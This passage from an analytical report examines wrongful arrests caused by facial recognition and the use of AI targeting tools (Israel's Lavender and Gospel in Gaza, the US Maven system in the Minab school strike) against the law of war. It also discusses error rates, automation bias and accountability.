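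The suit alleges that Heck asked for a warrant without investigating properly, and that Fargo failed to train and supervise its officers. It does not accuse Heck of running the search himself, and he did not run it. To hold the city liable, Lipps will probably have to show that its training should have covered leads from other police forces, and that better training would have prevented the arrest.

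The amount of damages could be harder to establish than the mistake itself. Lipps says in her own complaint that she spent part of the time in Tennessee resolving alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated offences. Fargo could argue that it should not pay for those months. Lipps could answer that she would have spent them at home if nobody had sought the warrant.

### What Detroit agreed to change

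Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 for shoplifting he had not committed. He sued the detective, the police chief and the city in April 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says the detective misled a judge by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time.

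The city settled in 2024 and paid Williams $300,000. It agreed that police would no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a line-up. It also agreed to train officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit could help people who never knew that software had identified them.

The new rule requires more than the Constitution did in Woodruff's case. Detroit police arrested her after a match and a line-up, which together are not enough under the settlement, yet she lost her suit against the detective. A negotiated settlement can therefore protect future suspects in ways that a court judgment might not.

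Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in July 2019, also settled in 2024. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* records that the city first raised most of the standard defences: the warrant was valid on its face, nobody had knowingly lied to the judge, the detective had immunity, and no city policy had caused the arrest. The city dropped its request for judgment without a trial in March 2024, and the case ended that August. Settlements pay victims sooner and spare them the risk of losing, but they create no precedent to help later claimants overcome qualified immunity.

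### Known cases, race and error rates

In June 2026, the ACLU counted 15 people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested because of a false match. The total depends on how such arrests are defined. The ACLU's list of states does not include Kentucky, so the count seems to leave out Osorio. The list also omits Minnesota, where police arrested Kylese Perryman over a carjacking and robbery. Spokesman-Recorder's *ACLU files lawsuit against Bloomington PD* (2023) quotes the ACLU's own Minnesota director blaming that arrest solely on facial recognition. Adding both men would bring the count to 17.

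The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because suspects may never learn about a search, and some innocent people plead guilty. Nobody knows how many searches American police run, so the rate of wrongful arrests per search is unknown and could still be low. But more than a dozen cases with such similar failures make it much harder to maintain that Robert Williams's arrest was an isolated mistake, as supporters of the technology called it.

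Most of the people on the list are Black, though Killinger and Kimberlee Williams are white. One explanation is that some software makes more false matches for Black faces, as the Cognitec software did in the British tests. At the lower threshold, its false match rate was 5.5 per cent for Black subjects and 0.04 per cent for white subjects. If these rates replaced the 1 per cent in the illustrative example, about one in 18 candidates would be wrong in searches for Black suspects, compared with about one in 2,400 for white suspects. The newer Idemia software had better results, which suggests that a large gap is not inevitable.

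Bias of this kind matters less in a search without a threshold, because the software returns a wrong person whenever the offender is missing from the database, whatever the offender's race. Other explanations may matter more in those cases. Police may search for Black suspects more often or hold more photographs of Black people, and witnesses tend to be worse at telling apart faces of another race. Three of the known cases come from Detroit, a mostly Black city. Researchers would need records of every search to separate these explanations, showing the software and threshold used, the race of the person in the picture, and whether an arrest followed.

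## Testing AI-assisted attacks against the law of war

Angela Lipps got out of jail by producing bank records that placed her in Tennessee, but someone whom an army mistakes for a fighter has no chance to present evidence before the strike. The law of war therefore makes the attacker responsible for checking beforehand. The best-documented test of that duty is Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza, in the war that began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023.

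### What the law asks of an attacker

The rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality appear in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not joined this treaty, but the same rules bind every state as customary law.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. In Gaza, Israel may lawfully attack members of Hamas's military wing, and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Hamas also governed the territory, so many people who worked for it, such as clerks and civil defence workers, were normally civilians. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are. An investigator examining a strike would ask why the commander believed the man targeted was a fighter, and what evidence suggested he was a civilian.

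Attackers must take precautions to protect civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, since an army may have an hour to check on a man asleep at home but not on a man firing a rocket. Whether the attackers took enough precautions therefore depends on which checks they skipped and whether they had time for them.

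The law of war's proportionality rule bans excessive civilian harm, even when the target is certainly a fighter. To apply it, an investigator needs to know how many civilians the commander expected to kill and what the army stood to gain.

All of these questions concern what the commander knew, or should have found out, before the attack. A strike that kills a family may be lawful if nobody could have known they were there, and a strike may be unlawful even if it happens to kill no civilians. A commander who relies on software must also consider its known error rate.

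### Lavender, The Gospel and Where's Daddy?

Lavender scores people. Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that it uses positive-unlabelled learning.

1. The army supplies data on people it has confirmed as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
2. The software looks for features these people share, in data such as phone records, movements, payments and family ties.
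3. It compares everyone else in Gaza with that pattern and gives each person a score from 1 to 100.
4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine". Its examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. People fleeing bombardment also change phones and addresses, so some of these features probably became less informative once the war started.

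The method also makes errors hard to measure, because it learns from confirmed militants and a large population of unknown status, with no list of confirmed civilians. Someone has to check a sample of the results by hand.

The Gospel lists buildings and other structures. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), these include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures that the army reportedly attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The law of war has no category for power targets, so each of these buildings would have to qualify as a military objective. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the Israeli military said that The Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

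Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm any other technical details. It also found that phone location data are not accurate enough to show that a specific person is in a specific place.

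The army also needs to estimate how many civilians are in the house. Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data for such estimates in the source code of an Israeli military website, apparently published there by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Another military tool tracked more than a million phones to monitor evacuation. If people have no electricity to charge their phones, such a tool may show a street as empty when families still live there.

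### What the officers described

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, drew on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these tools during the war.

In earlier wars, they said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long process in which officers established who the person was and where he lived. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* adds, from The Guardian's interviews, that several officers would discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off. After 7 October, the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used Lavender to find them.

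Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found 90 per cent of the results accurate. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A senior officer identified as B. said that the remaining review took about 20 seconds per target, to check that the voice on the phone was male. The military wings have no women, so a female voice meant a mistake. A man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass this check. B. said that most of the mistakes happened because the target had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else.

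Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter, and that it several times approved more than 100 for a senior commander. Three said the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, which brought down the whole house, because guided bombs were expensive and scarce.

Some of these claims have stronger evidence than others. Four people support the figure of 37,000, but the figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer describing his own routine. Two of the officers reported the civilian allowance, and Abraham says in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that The New York Times later confirmed the figure of 20. Some of the officers defended what they had done, which makes their accounts more credible. One had little reason to invent the practice because he thought it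 was justified, arguing that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army had to accept the software's margin of error.

### The Israeli military's reply

The military rejects this account in a statement that the Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own additional restrictions.

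According to the statement, members of an organised armed group and people who directly participate in hostilities are lawful targets, and Israel's policy on this did not change during the war. The statement also says that the military's procedures require an assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that the military does not make these assessments by category. It says commanders do not strike when the civilian harm would be excessive, and that they judge this on the information available before the strike, not on the result.

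The military also said that it chooses munitions to suit the building and its surroundings, including the possible effects on nearby civilians. It said that unguided bombs are standard in developed armies and that its aircraft calculate the release point precisely, but that the clear majority of the munitions it uses are precision-guided. It said that it tries to reduce harm to civilians as far as feasible and investigates exceptional incidents. It accused Hamas of systematically using civilians as human shields and fighting from homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities. It said that it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

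The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers had said publicly. In February 2023, Unit 8200's head of AI gave a talk about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in 2021. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that humans made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. The military could perhaps answer that the database and the scoring tool are separate. *Stop Saying "AI"* notes that Israel has played the system down by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet.

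Hamas denies using human shields. The six officers largely agreed with the military that Hamas operates among civilians and runs tunnels under hospitals and schools. But several said the army routinely chose to bomb suspected militants in homes where no military activity was taking place. A violation by Hamas would not release Israel from its own duties to civilians.

Both accounts could be accurate, because much of the rest of the reply describes what the directives require, while the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) compares the two, including the defenders' claim that lawyers and commanders review the proposed targets and sometimes reject them. That claim could be checked against the army's records. If one in ten of the people on the list did not belong there, an effective independent review should have rejected roughly one in ten. A rejection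 rate near zero would support B.'s account.

### What "90 per cent accurate" means

The figure has at least two possible meanings, which imply very different numbers of mistakes. It could mean that nine in ten of the people Lavender marked were fighters, in which case 3,700 of the 37,000 were not.

It could also mean that the software correctly classifies nine in ten fighters and nine in ten non-fighters. Suppose, for illustration, that it scores 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and misclassifies 10 per cent of each group.

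| Illustrative example | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Other men | 47,000 | 423,000 | 470,000 |
| Total | 74,000 | 426,000 | 500,000 |

The software now marks 74,000 men, only about 36 per cent of whom are fighters. There are so many more civilians than fighters that wrongly marking 10 per cent of the civilians adds more names than correctly marking 90 per cent of the fighters.

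Abraham's account fits the first meaning, because the officers checked a sample of people whom Lavender had already marked. But 3,700 is probably too low. The officers reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, a looser standard than membership of its military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. If the officers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly marked.

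The threshold also changed after the check. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that when the definition of a Hamas operative was broader, the system began to return police officers and civil defence staff. Suppose that 20,000 people scored above the original threshold and 90 per cent of them were fighters, while only 60 per cent of the next 17,000 were. The list would contain 8,800 people who were not fighters, even though an officer quoting the original check would still call it 90 per cent accurate.

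Phone tracking adds more mistakes. If nine in ten marked men are fighters, and the alert correctly places the marked man at home eight times in ten, about 72 in 100 strikes hit a house with a fighter in it. These rates are invented too, but the officers said the army sometimes bombed a house when the target was not there.

### Experiments on automation bias

The military's main safeguard is the analyst's independent examination, so it matters how well people check a computer's recommendation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid monitored the instruments less well than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

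*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports an experiment closer to targeting. Volunteers decided whether people in briefly shown images were enemies or civilians, and whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decision, which made them substantially less accurate than they had been on their own.

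Experience with AI may reduce automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with or without advice from an algorithm. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust the advice slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests armies could reduce the bias by training their analysts properly, although members of the public looking at pictures of aircraft are a poor proxy for intelligence officers at war.

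The experiments explain only part of what the officers described. Automation bias affects people who are free to check a system's output but don't check it well enough. According to Abraham's sources, the army told officers to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order and did not require them to look at the underlying intelligence. Better-trained analysts would not have changed that policy. B. did show something like the bias when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, though he may have been right to doubt the soldier's judgment.

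The findings are more troubling for the practice the military says it follows, because an analyst who sees Lavender's result before examining the evidence may tend to confirm it. The examination would then be less independent than it looks. The army could reduce this risk by having some analysts assess a file without knowing the score.

### Whether the reported practice was lawful

In *Automating civilian harm* (June 2026), Woodcock and Rehak argue that Israel's use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. Part of the difficulty is that the score measures how closely someone resembles known militants, while the legal test is whether he is one. Human Rights Watch concludes that if Israeli forces acted on the tools' output without enough scrutiny, as reported, and harmed civilians, they violated the law of war, and the attacks could amount to war crimes. UN special rapporteurs,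 who are independent experts who cannot bind states, condemned the use of the systems, according to OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024).

Others think the tools are lawful and that any fault lies in how commanders told people to use them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI could improve military targeting but that the evidence points to Israel using it more for speed than accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems. No rule of the law of war forbids statistical evidence, and human analysts also infer membership in an armed group from calls and contacts. If officers used Lavender's score as a reason to investigate someone and then did so properly, it would be hard to call the software unlawful.

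The two sides disagree less about the reported facts than it first appears, and someone who thinks the software is lawful can still condemn a 20-second check. They still disagree mainly about whether a thorough check could make Lavender acceptable. Human Rights Watch doubts it, because nobody can see how the software arrived at a score. An analyst wouldn't need to know that if they had independent evidence about the man, but would have nothing to examine if they had only the score.

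The strongest case against the reported practice concerns precautions, because it does not depend on Lavender's true error rate. The army knew that about one result in ten was wrong and kept a check that could not find wrongly marked men, so it would have to show that a better check was not feasible. Reviewing all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Working eight hours a day, 100 analysts would finish the longer review in just over three weeks. Nobody outside the army knows how many analysts it could spare. Some targets were urgent, though a junior fighter who goes home every night usually is not.

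Distinction is harder to judge. The law sets no threshold for how sure a commander must be, and in an emergency 90 per cent might be enough for a reasonable belief. However, that figure describes the whole list, and the attacker has to decide about each man individually. If a man's file shows that he is a civil defence worker, the list's average accuracy does not make him a fighter.

Whether the allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths was proportionate depends on how it was used. It could be lawful as a ceiling above which an officer needed higher approval, if somebody still weighed each strike below it. The officers described it as a standing permission that applied to all junior targets, with nobody comparing the target's military value with the expected civilian deaths. The military says it always makes that comparison. If the officers are right, the practice was unlawful even when Lavender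 had correctly identified a fighter. One of them called junior militants "garbage targets" because they mattered so little, which makes 15 expected civilian deaths very difficult to justify.

### More targets and a higher permitted toll

*'A Mass Assassination Factory'* (Abraham, 2023) names three causes of the destruction in Gaza: wider permission to bomb non-military targets, looser limits on civilian deaths, and AI that produced more targets. The AI mainly affects how many strikes are possible, while the limits on civilian deaths affect how many civilians each strike is allowed to kill.

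| Illustrative campaign | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few targets, low allowance | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Many targets, low allowance | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Few targets, high allowance | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Many targets, high allowance | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

More targets alone add 1,800 deaths, and a higher allowance alone adds 800. Together they add 9,800. Most of the increase happens only when both change, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the deaths "AI caused". Perfectly accurate software would not prevent the civilian deaths in the last row, because those civilians die alongside correctly identified fighters.

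B. said that after the first week the army cut the allowance from 15 to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" because whole families were at home. The army later raised the limit again. Lavender was still available when the limit was five, so on this account a human decision about how many deaths were acceptable determined which of its targets the air force could bomb.

The evidence that software increased the number of targets is also fairly good. Human Rights Watch reports that Israeli officers have publicly said the tools generate as many targets in days as used to take a year. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, roughly three times the 2014 rate or more.

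But the demand for targets came from people. According to a report in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, recounted by Ben Daniel, the chief of staff told a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" When told that the army did not have that many approved, he reportedly replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. In the London Review of Books, a reservist says his commander turned a surveillance unit into a targeting unit to show some success, and people with no part in Hamas's military operations became potential targets. An officer cited by Abraham added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

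A government that wanted this much bombing might have ordered it without the software, though with less pretence of individual targeting. Ben Daniel thinks AI was essential both to reach this scale and to make the bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The claim about scale is plausible for the junior fighters, whom the army could not have identified quickly by hand, but weaker for tower blocks, which are easy to find on a map.

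His second claim identifies a real limit of the three rules. They apply to one attack at a time, so a lawyer could approve every strike on a list without ever considering the total. Other bodies of law do cover the total, including the law on genocide. Allegations that Israel has violated that law are before international courts, and Israel denies them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly attributes Lavender's effect to a combination of its links with other military systems, loose definitions of a target and the 10 per cent error rate.

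The army clearly did not strike everyone on the list and kill the maximum permitted number of civilians each time, so the list and the allowance do not show how many people died. Fifteen civilians for each of 37,000 people would be 555,000 deaths. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) gives the Gaza health authorities' figure for the whole campaign as more than 73,000.

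### New evidence since 2025

In 2025, Abraham and colleagues revealed an internal Israeli intelligence database that implied that 83 per cent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. The figure comes from comparing the number of fighters the database listed as dead with the overall death toll, so it counts any fighters the army had not identified among the civilians. It also includes deaths from ground fighting. It is therefore weak evidence of Lavender's accuracy, but it is evidence of how deadly the campaign as a whole was for civilians, from a source with no obvious reason to exaggerate. A separate investigation that year, into Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians, led the company to cut off some of its services to Israeli military intelligence.

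The main new testimony comes from the documentary *NAZA*, which premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. Its title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years and concealed their identities. They had published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the 24 may include some of the six officers from 2024. An investigator should therefore not count the film as fully independent confirmation.

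The film's main contribution is evidence of what the attackers knew. One officer describes hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was going about its evening, with a television on or a baby crying, and then cleared the strike. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, officers said that the system drew on thousands of hacked phones, and that the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone were enough to trigger an attack. If that is true, the army learned from the same information that the target was home and that a child was probably there too, so the commander could not claim to have been unaware of the civilians.

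Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional and not a by-product of the war. The testimony about families is evidence that officers expected civilian deaths. More evidence is needed to prove that the deaths were the purpose, although one officer said he understood that "the objective is to destroy".

On 11 September, the Israeli military (IDF) categorically rejected the allegations and said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. Three days later, it called the claim that it had approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians "completely false" (Ynet, *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths*, 2026). *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes a longer rebuttal on 1 October, in which the military also denied letting AI select targets or ignoring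 the outcomes of strikes.

i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports a further objection from that rebuttal, that the film relies on uncorroborated testimony from junior intelligence personnel. This is a more serious criticism than the first one. A junior officer may know exactly how he checked a target and nothing about what a general weighed before approving the strike, so the witnesses are better evidence on verification than on proportionality.

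The army probably holds the evidence that would settle much of this. Officers say they calculated the expected number of civilian deaths before each strike, and the army says it assesses every target individually. If either account is true, the army should have a file for each house it attacked, showing the estimate, the military advantage the commander expected, and who approved the attack.

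## The strike on the school in Minab, Iran

The US military has faced similar questions about its own targeting software since 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran. That morning, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the southern province of Hormozgan, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026), called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

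The public evidence leaves little doubt that the missiles were American. It is less clear why the military treated the school as a target and how much the Maven Smart System contributed. A Pentagon inquiry has reportedly examined both questions, but the Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October.

### From naval building to school

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that walls had separated it from the base since at least 2016, according to JURIST's *Rights group demands accountability for US strike on Iran school* (2026). The school had also been easy to find online for years. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) states that by February 2026 publicly available satellite images showed the building was in civilian use.

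The US Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to military commands, still coded the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) reportedly used that record to create coordinates for the strike without comparing it with current images. An analyst had reportedly left a note about the site in another software tool, but that tool was not linked to the target database, so an officer working from the database would not have seen it.

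There may have been further warnings, in a database, that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an Iranian state media report based on CNN's reporting, says that senior commanders bypassed them.

These accounts describe different failures. If nobody compared the record with a recent image, officers neglected a basic check. If an analyst noticed something but the information never reached the target database, the military had organised its records badly. A commander who bypassed a warning would be much more culpable, because he would have known of the risk. But the reported warnings seem to have been general, and a general warning that many records are old is weaker evidence against him than a warning about this building.

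The wrong label probably also weakened the later safeguards. The US military keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals, but the list can't protect a school that the military has recorded as a naval building. Staff also estimate how many civilians an attack may harm, but if they believe a building is military, they will look for civilians in the houses around it and may never consider that the people inside are pupils.

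### The attack

The strike took place on Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which also investigated the enforcement of compulsory veiling, put it between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m., according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026). Orenstein puts it slightly earlier, between about 10.00 and 10.45.

The mission found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. Children went upstairs when the first one hit the lower floor, and many of them died when the second hit the floor above. Witnesses also told Middle East Eye that a teacher and the principal moved pupils after the first explosion.

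Some reports call this a "double tap", which usually means a second strike timed to hit survivors or rescuers. The order of events doesn't prove that intent. Military planners may assign two missiles to one building to make sure of destroying it, and the second will then hit anyone who has taken shelter there. Records of the mission plan would show whether the US military had programmed both missiles in advance.

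Investigators' counts of the impacts differ, which may be partly because some counted explosions and others counted damaged structures. The UN mission found seven detonation points across the school and the base. Human Rights Watch (2026) found at least eight in satellite images from 4 March, and at five of them the damage suggested that a munition had entered through the roof before exploding. Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 other structures. In all three accounts, the attack covered a whole compound and treated the school as one of its buildings, a very different pattern from the one a single missile that missed the base would have left.

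Several independent reasons support attributing the missiles to the United States. Organisations that specialise in identifying weapons told the UN mission that the munition was a Tomahawk. The investigative group Bellingcat located where a video released by Iran's Mehr news agency was filmed. It shows a missile plunging steeply towards the base. John Gilbert of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said the video "conclusively shows a Tomahawk cruise missile". Shalev (2026) notes in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the United States was the only country in the war firing Tomahawks. Shalev also reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

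### How many people died

The first published figures for children killed were probably too high. In early March, Global News reported that a panel of UN experts, separate from the fact-finding mission, had cited reports of more than 160 dead children. Later that month, OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) gave a reported total of 168 deaths, including teachers and other staff.

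A report from the Iranian newspaper Sharq shows how total deaths can be confused with deaths of children. The introduction to the English version of Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026) lists 168 dead, including 110 students, but the title refers to 167 students. The panel's early figure may likewise have counted all the dead as children.

| Source | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| UN expert panel, in Global News | not given | more than 160 |
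| Türk, in OHCHR | 168 | not given separately |
| Mohammadi | 168 | 110 students |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156 | 120 schoolchildren |
| Amnesty International | 156 | more than 120 |
| Independent investigators, in Shalev | 157 | 123 |

The last row appears to be the UN mission's count. The prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, listed 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. These add up to 155, one fewer than his total. The counts of 120 and 123 may also differ in whom they include, because a child who died at the school was not necessarily a pupil there.

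The legal analysis is much the same whether the attack killed 156 people or 168, but the families need an accurate list of names if the United States ever pays compensation.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System, which the US military had already used in Iraq and Syria, covers most of the targeting cycle.

1. The platform collects satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intelligence reports and records of known sites, and shows them on a shared map.
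2. Computer-vision software marks objects such as vehicles and buildings. Other software can rank or recommend possible targets.
3. A user opens one of these items, reviews the information attached to it and nominates it as a target. Other staff can then add intelligence or legal advice.
4. The software suggests which aircraft, ship or missile could carry out the attack, taking into account factors such as distance and available weapons.
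5. A commander approves or rejects the strike. Staff can later record the damage on the same platform.

The main benefit is speed, because staff no longer have to copy information between systems or wait for a colleague to send a file. The platform can also help protect civilians if someone has entered accurate information about where they are.

Computer vision would have been of limited help in Minab. An algorithm can recognise a building from above, but the roof may look much the same whether sailors or pupils use the building. Information about who uses it comes from older records, recent images of the grounds, and people who know the area. If the record is wrong, Maven can show the error to more people and assign a weapon to the building sooner.

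Preparing targets faster also lets more outdated records through. Suppose that 1 per cent of the buildings in a target database are no longer military. Staff who prepare 100 targets a day will include about one such building. If software lets the same staff prepare 1,000, they will include about ten, unless they also check ten times as many records. This increase would occur even if the software itself made no errors.

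### What Maven did in Minab

In March 2026, the news outlet Semafor reported that sources familiar with the strike blamed human error and outdated data. That account is well supported, since the building had changed use years earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had not updated its record, and officers did not check it. This kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps and databases.

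A Bloomberg investigation in September attributed a larger role to Maven. It cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who said that Maven had recommended the site and that staff had trusted the system too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the causes they gave as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline goes too far, because AI is one of four contributing causes in the summary and the Pentagon has not published any conclusion about it.

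The two accounts can be reconciled. An officer who accepts a recommendation without checking it has made a human error, and the recommendation may have been wrong because the data were out of date. The Arms Control Association's report of an AI-generated target list also fits this explanation. How much difference Maven made remains uncertain.

Maven may have merely displayed the old record, in which case officers using an older system would probably have seen the same label and made the same mistake. Maven may instead have selected the building from a large number of sites and moved it up the list, so that without the software the military would not have attacked it that day. However, the naval base next door was an obvious target in a war with Iran. Planners would probably have attacked the base anyway, and anyone working from the old record would have thought the school was part of it.

 

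A third possibility is automation bias, in which staff treated the recommendation as proof that somebody had already verified the target. Maven would then have caused harm by making staff less likely to check the target, even though it had correctly reproduced the record it was given. This explanation best fits Bloomberg's account. Investigators could test it with the system's logs, if these show which images the staff opened.

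Each set of sources may also have had reasons to favour its own explanation. People who run or sell Maven would rather blame a database, while officers who approved the strike might prefer to blame the software. Bloomberg's sources had the advantage of speaking after months of investigation, but outsiders cannot check their claims against the review.

News reports also said that the military was using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, within Maven. Claude can summarise intelligence reports and answer analysts' questions, so it could have repeated the wrong label convincingly. No public evidence shows that it did so, or that it chose the school. The known chain of errors runs from an old intelligence record to coordinates that officers created, and it could have happened without a language model. Claude's presence in Maven is therefore weak evidence that it contributed to these deaths,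 and a decisive role looks unlikely.

### Cuts to the civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon has fewer people than it once did whose job is to notice mistakes of this kind. In 2022, it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, then set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise commands and spread lessons from earlier strikes. The Intercept reported that the department cut more than three-quarters of the centre's staff during 2025 while introducing AI tools to assess the risk to civilians.

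According to Bloomberg's sources, the reduced civilian-harm staff did not assess the Minab site. The staff cuts are therefore a plausible contributing cause, because a specialist looking for schools near the base could have found this one online. But a larger staff might not have reviewed the building before the first day of the war, or might have started from the same target record and concentrated on the surrounding streets.

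The case for such staff depends on their checking the military's database independently, as somebody needed to do in Minab. A reviewer who searches local websites and looks at new images can catch an error that a software tool mapping civilians from the same database would probably repeat. The Maven-based tool that a defence official praised to The Intercept may still protect civilians in other strikes, particularly where it uses fresh data.

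Lack of time was probably not the main obstacle to checking the building. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and the building had stood in the same place for years. Ten analysts could check a hypothetical list of 1,000 buildings in about three working days, spending 15 minutes on each.

### What the UN mission found

The UN mission published its report in September 2026. It used interviews with 73 people, satellite images, videos, photographs, munitions analysis and Iranian official statements. Not all the interviews concerned Minab, because the report also covered Iran's violent suppression of protests. The mission found that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity, which makes it hard to dismiss the report as favourable to Tehran.

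The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. Shalev quotes the mission as describing the crime as "launching an indiscriminate attack resulting in loss of life or injury to civilians". The mission considered the school clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use.

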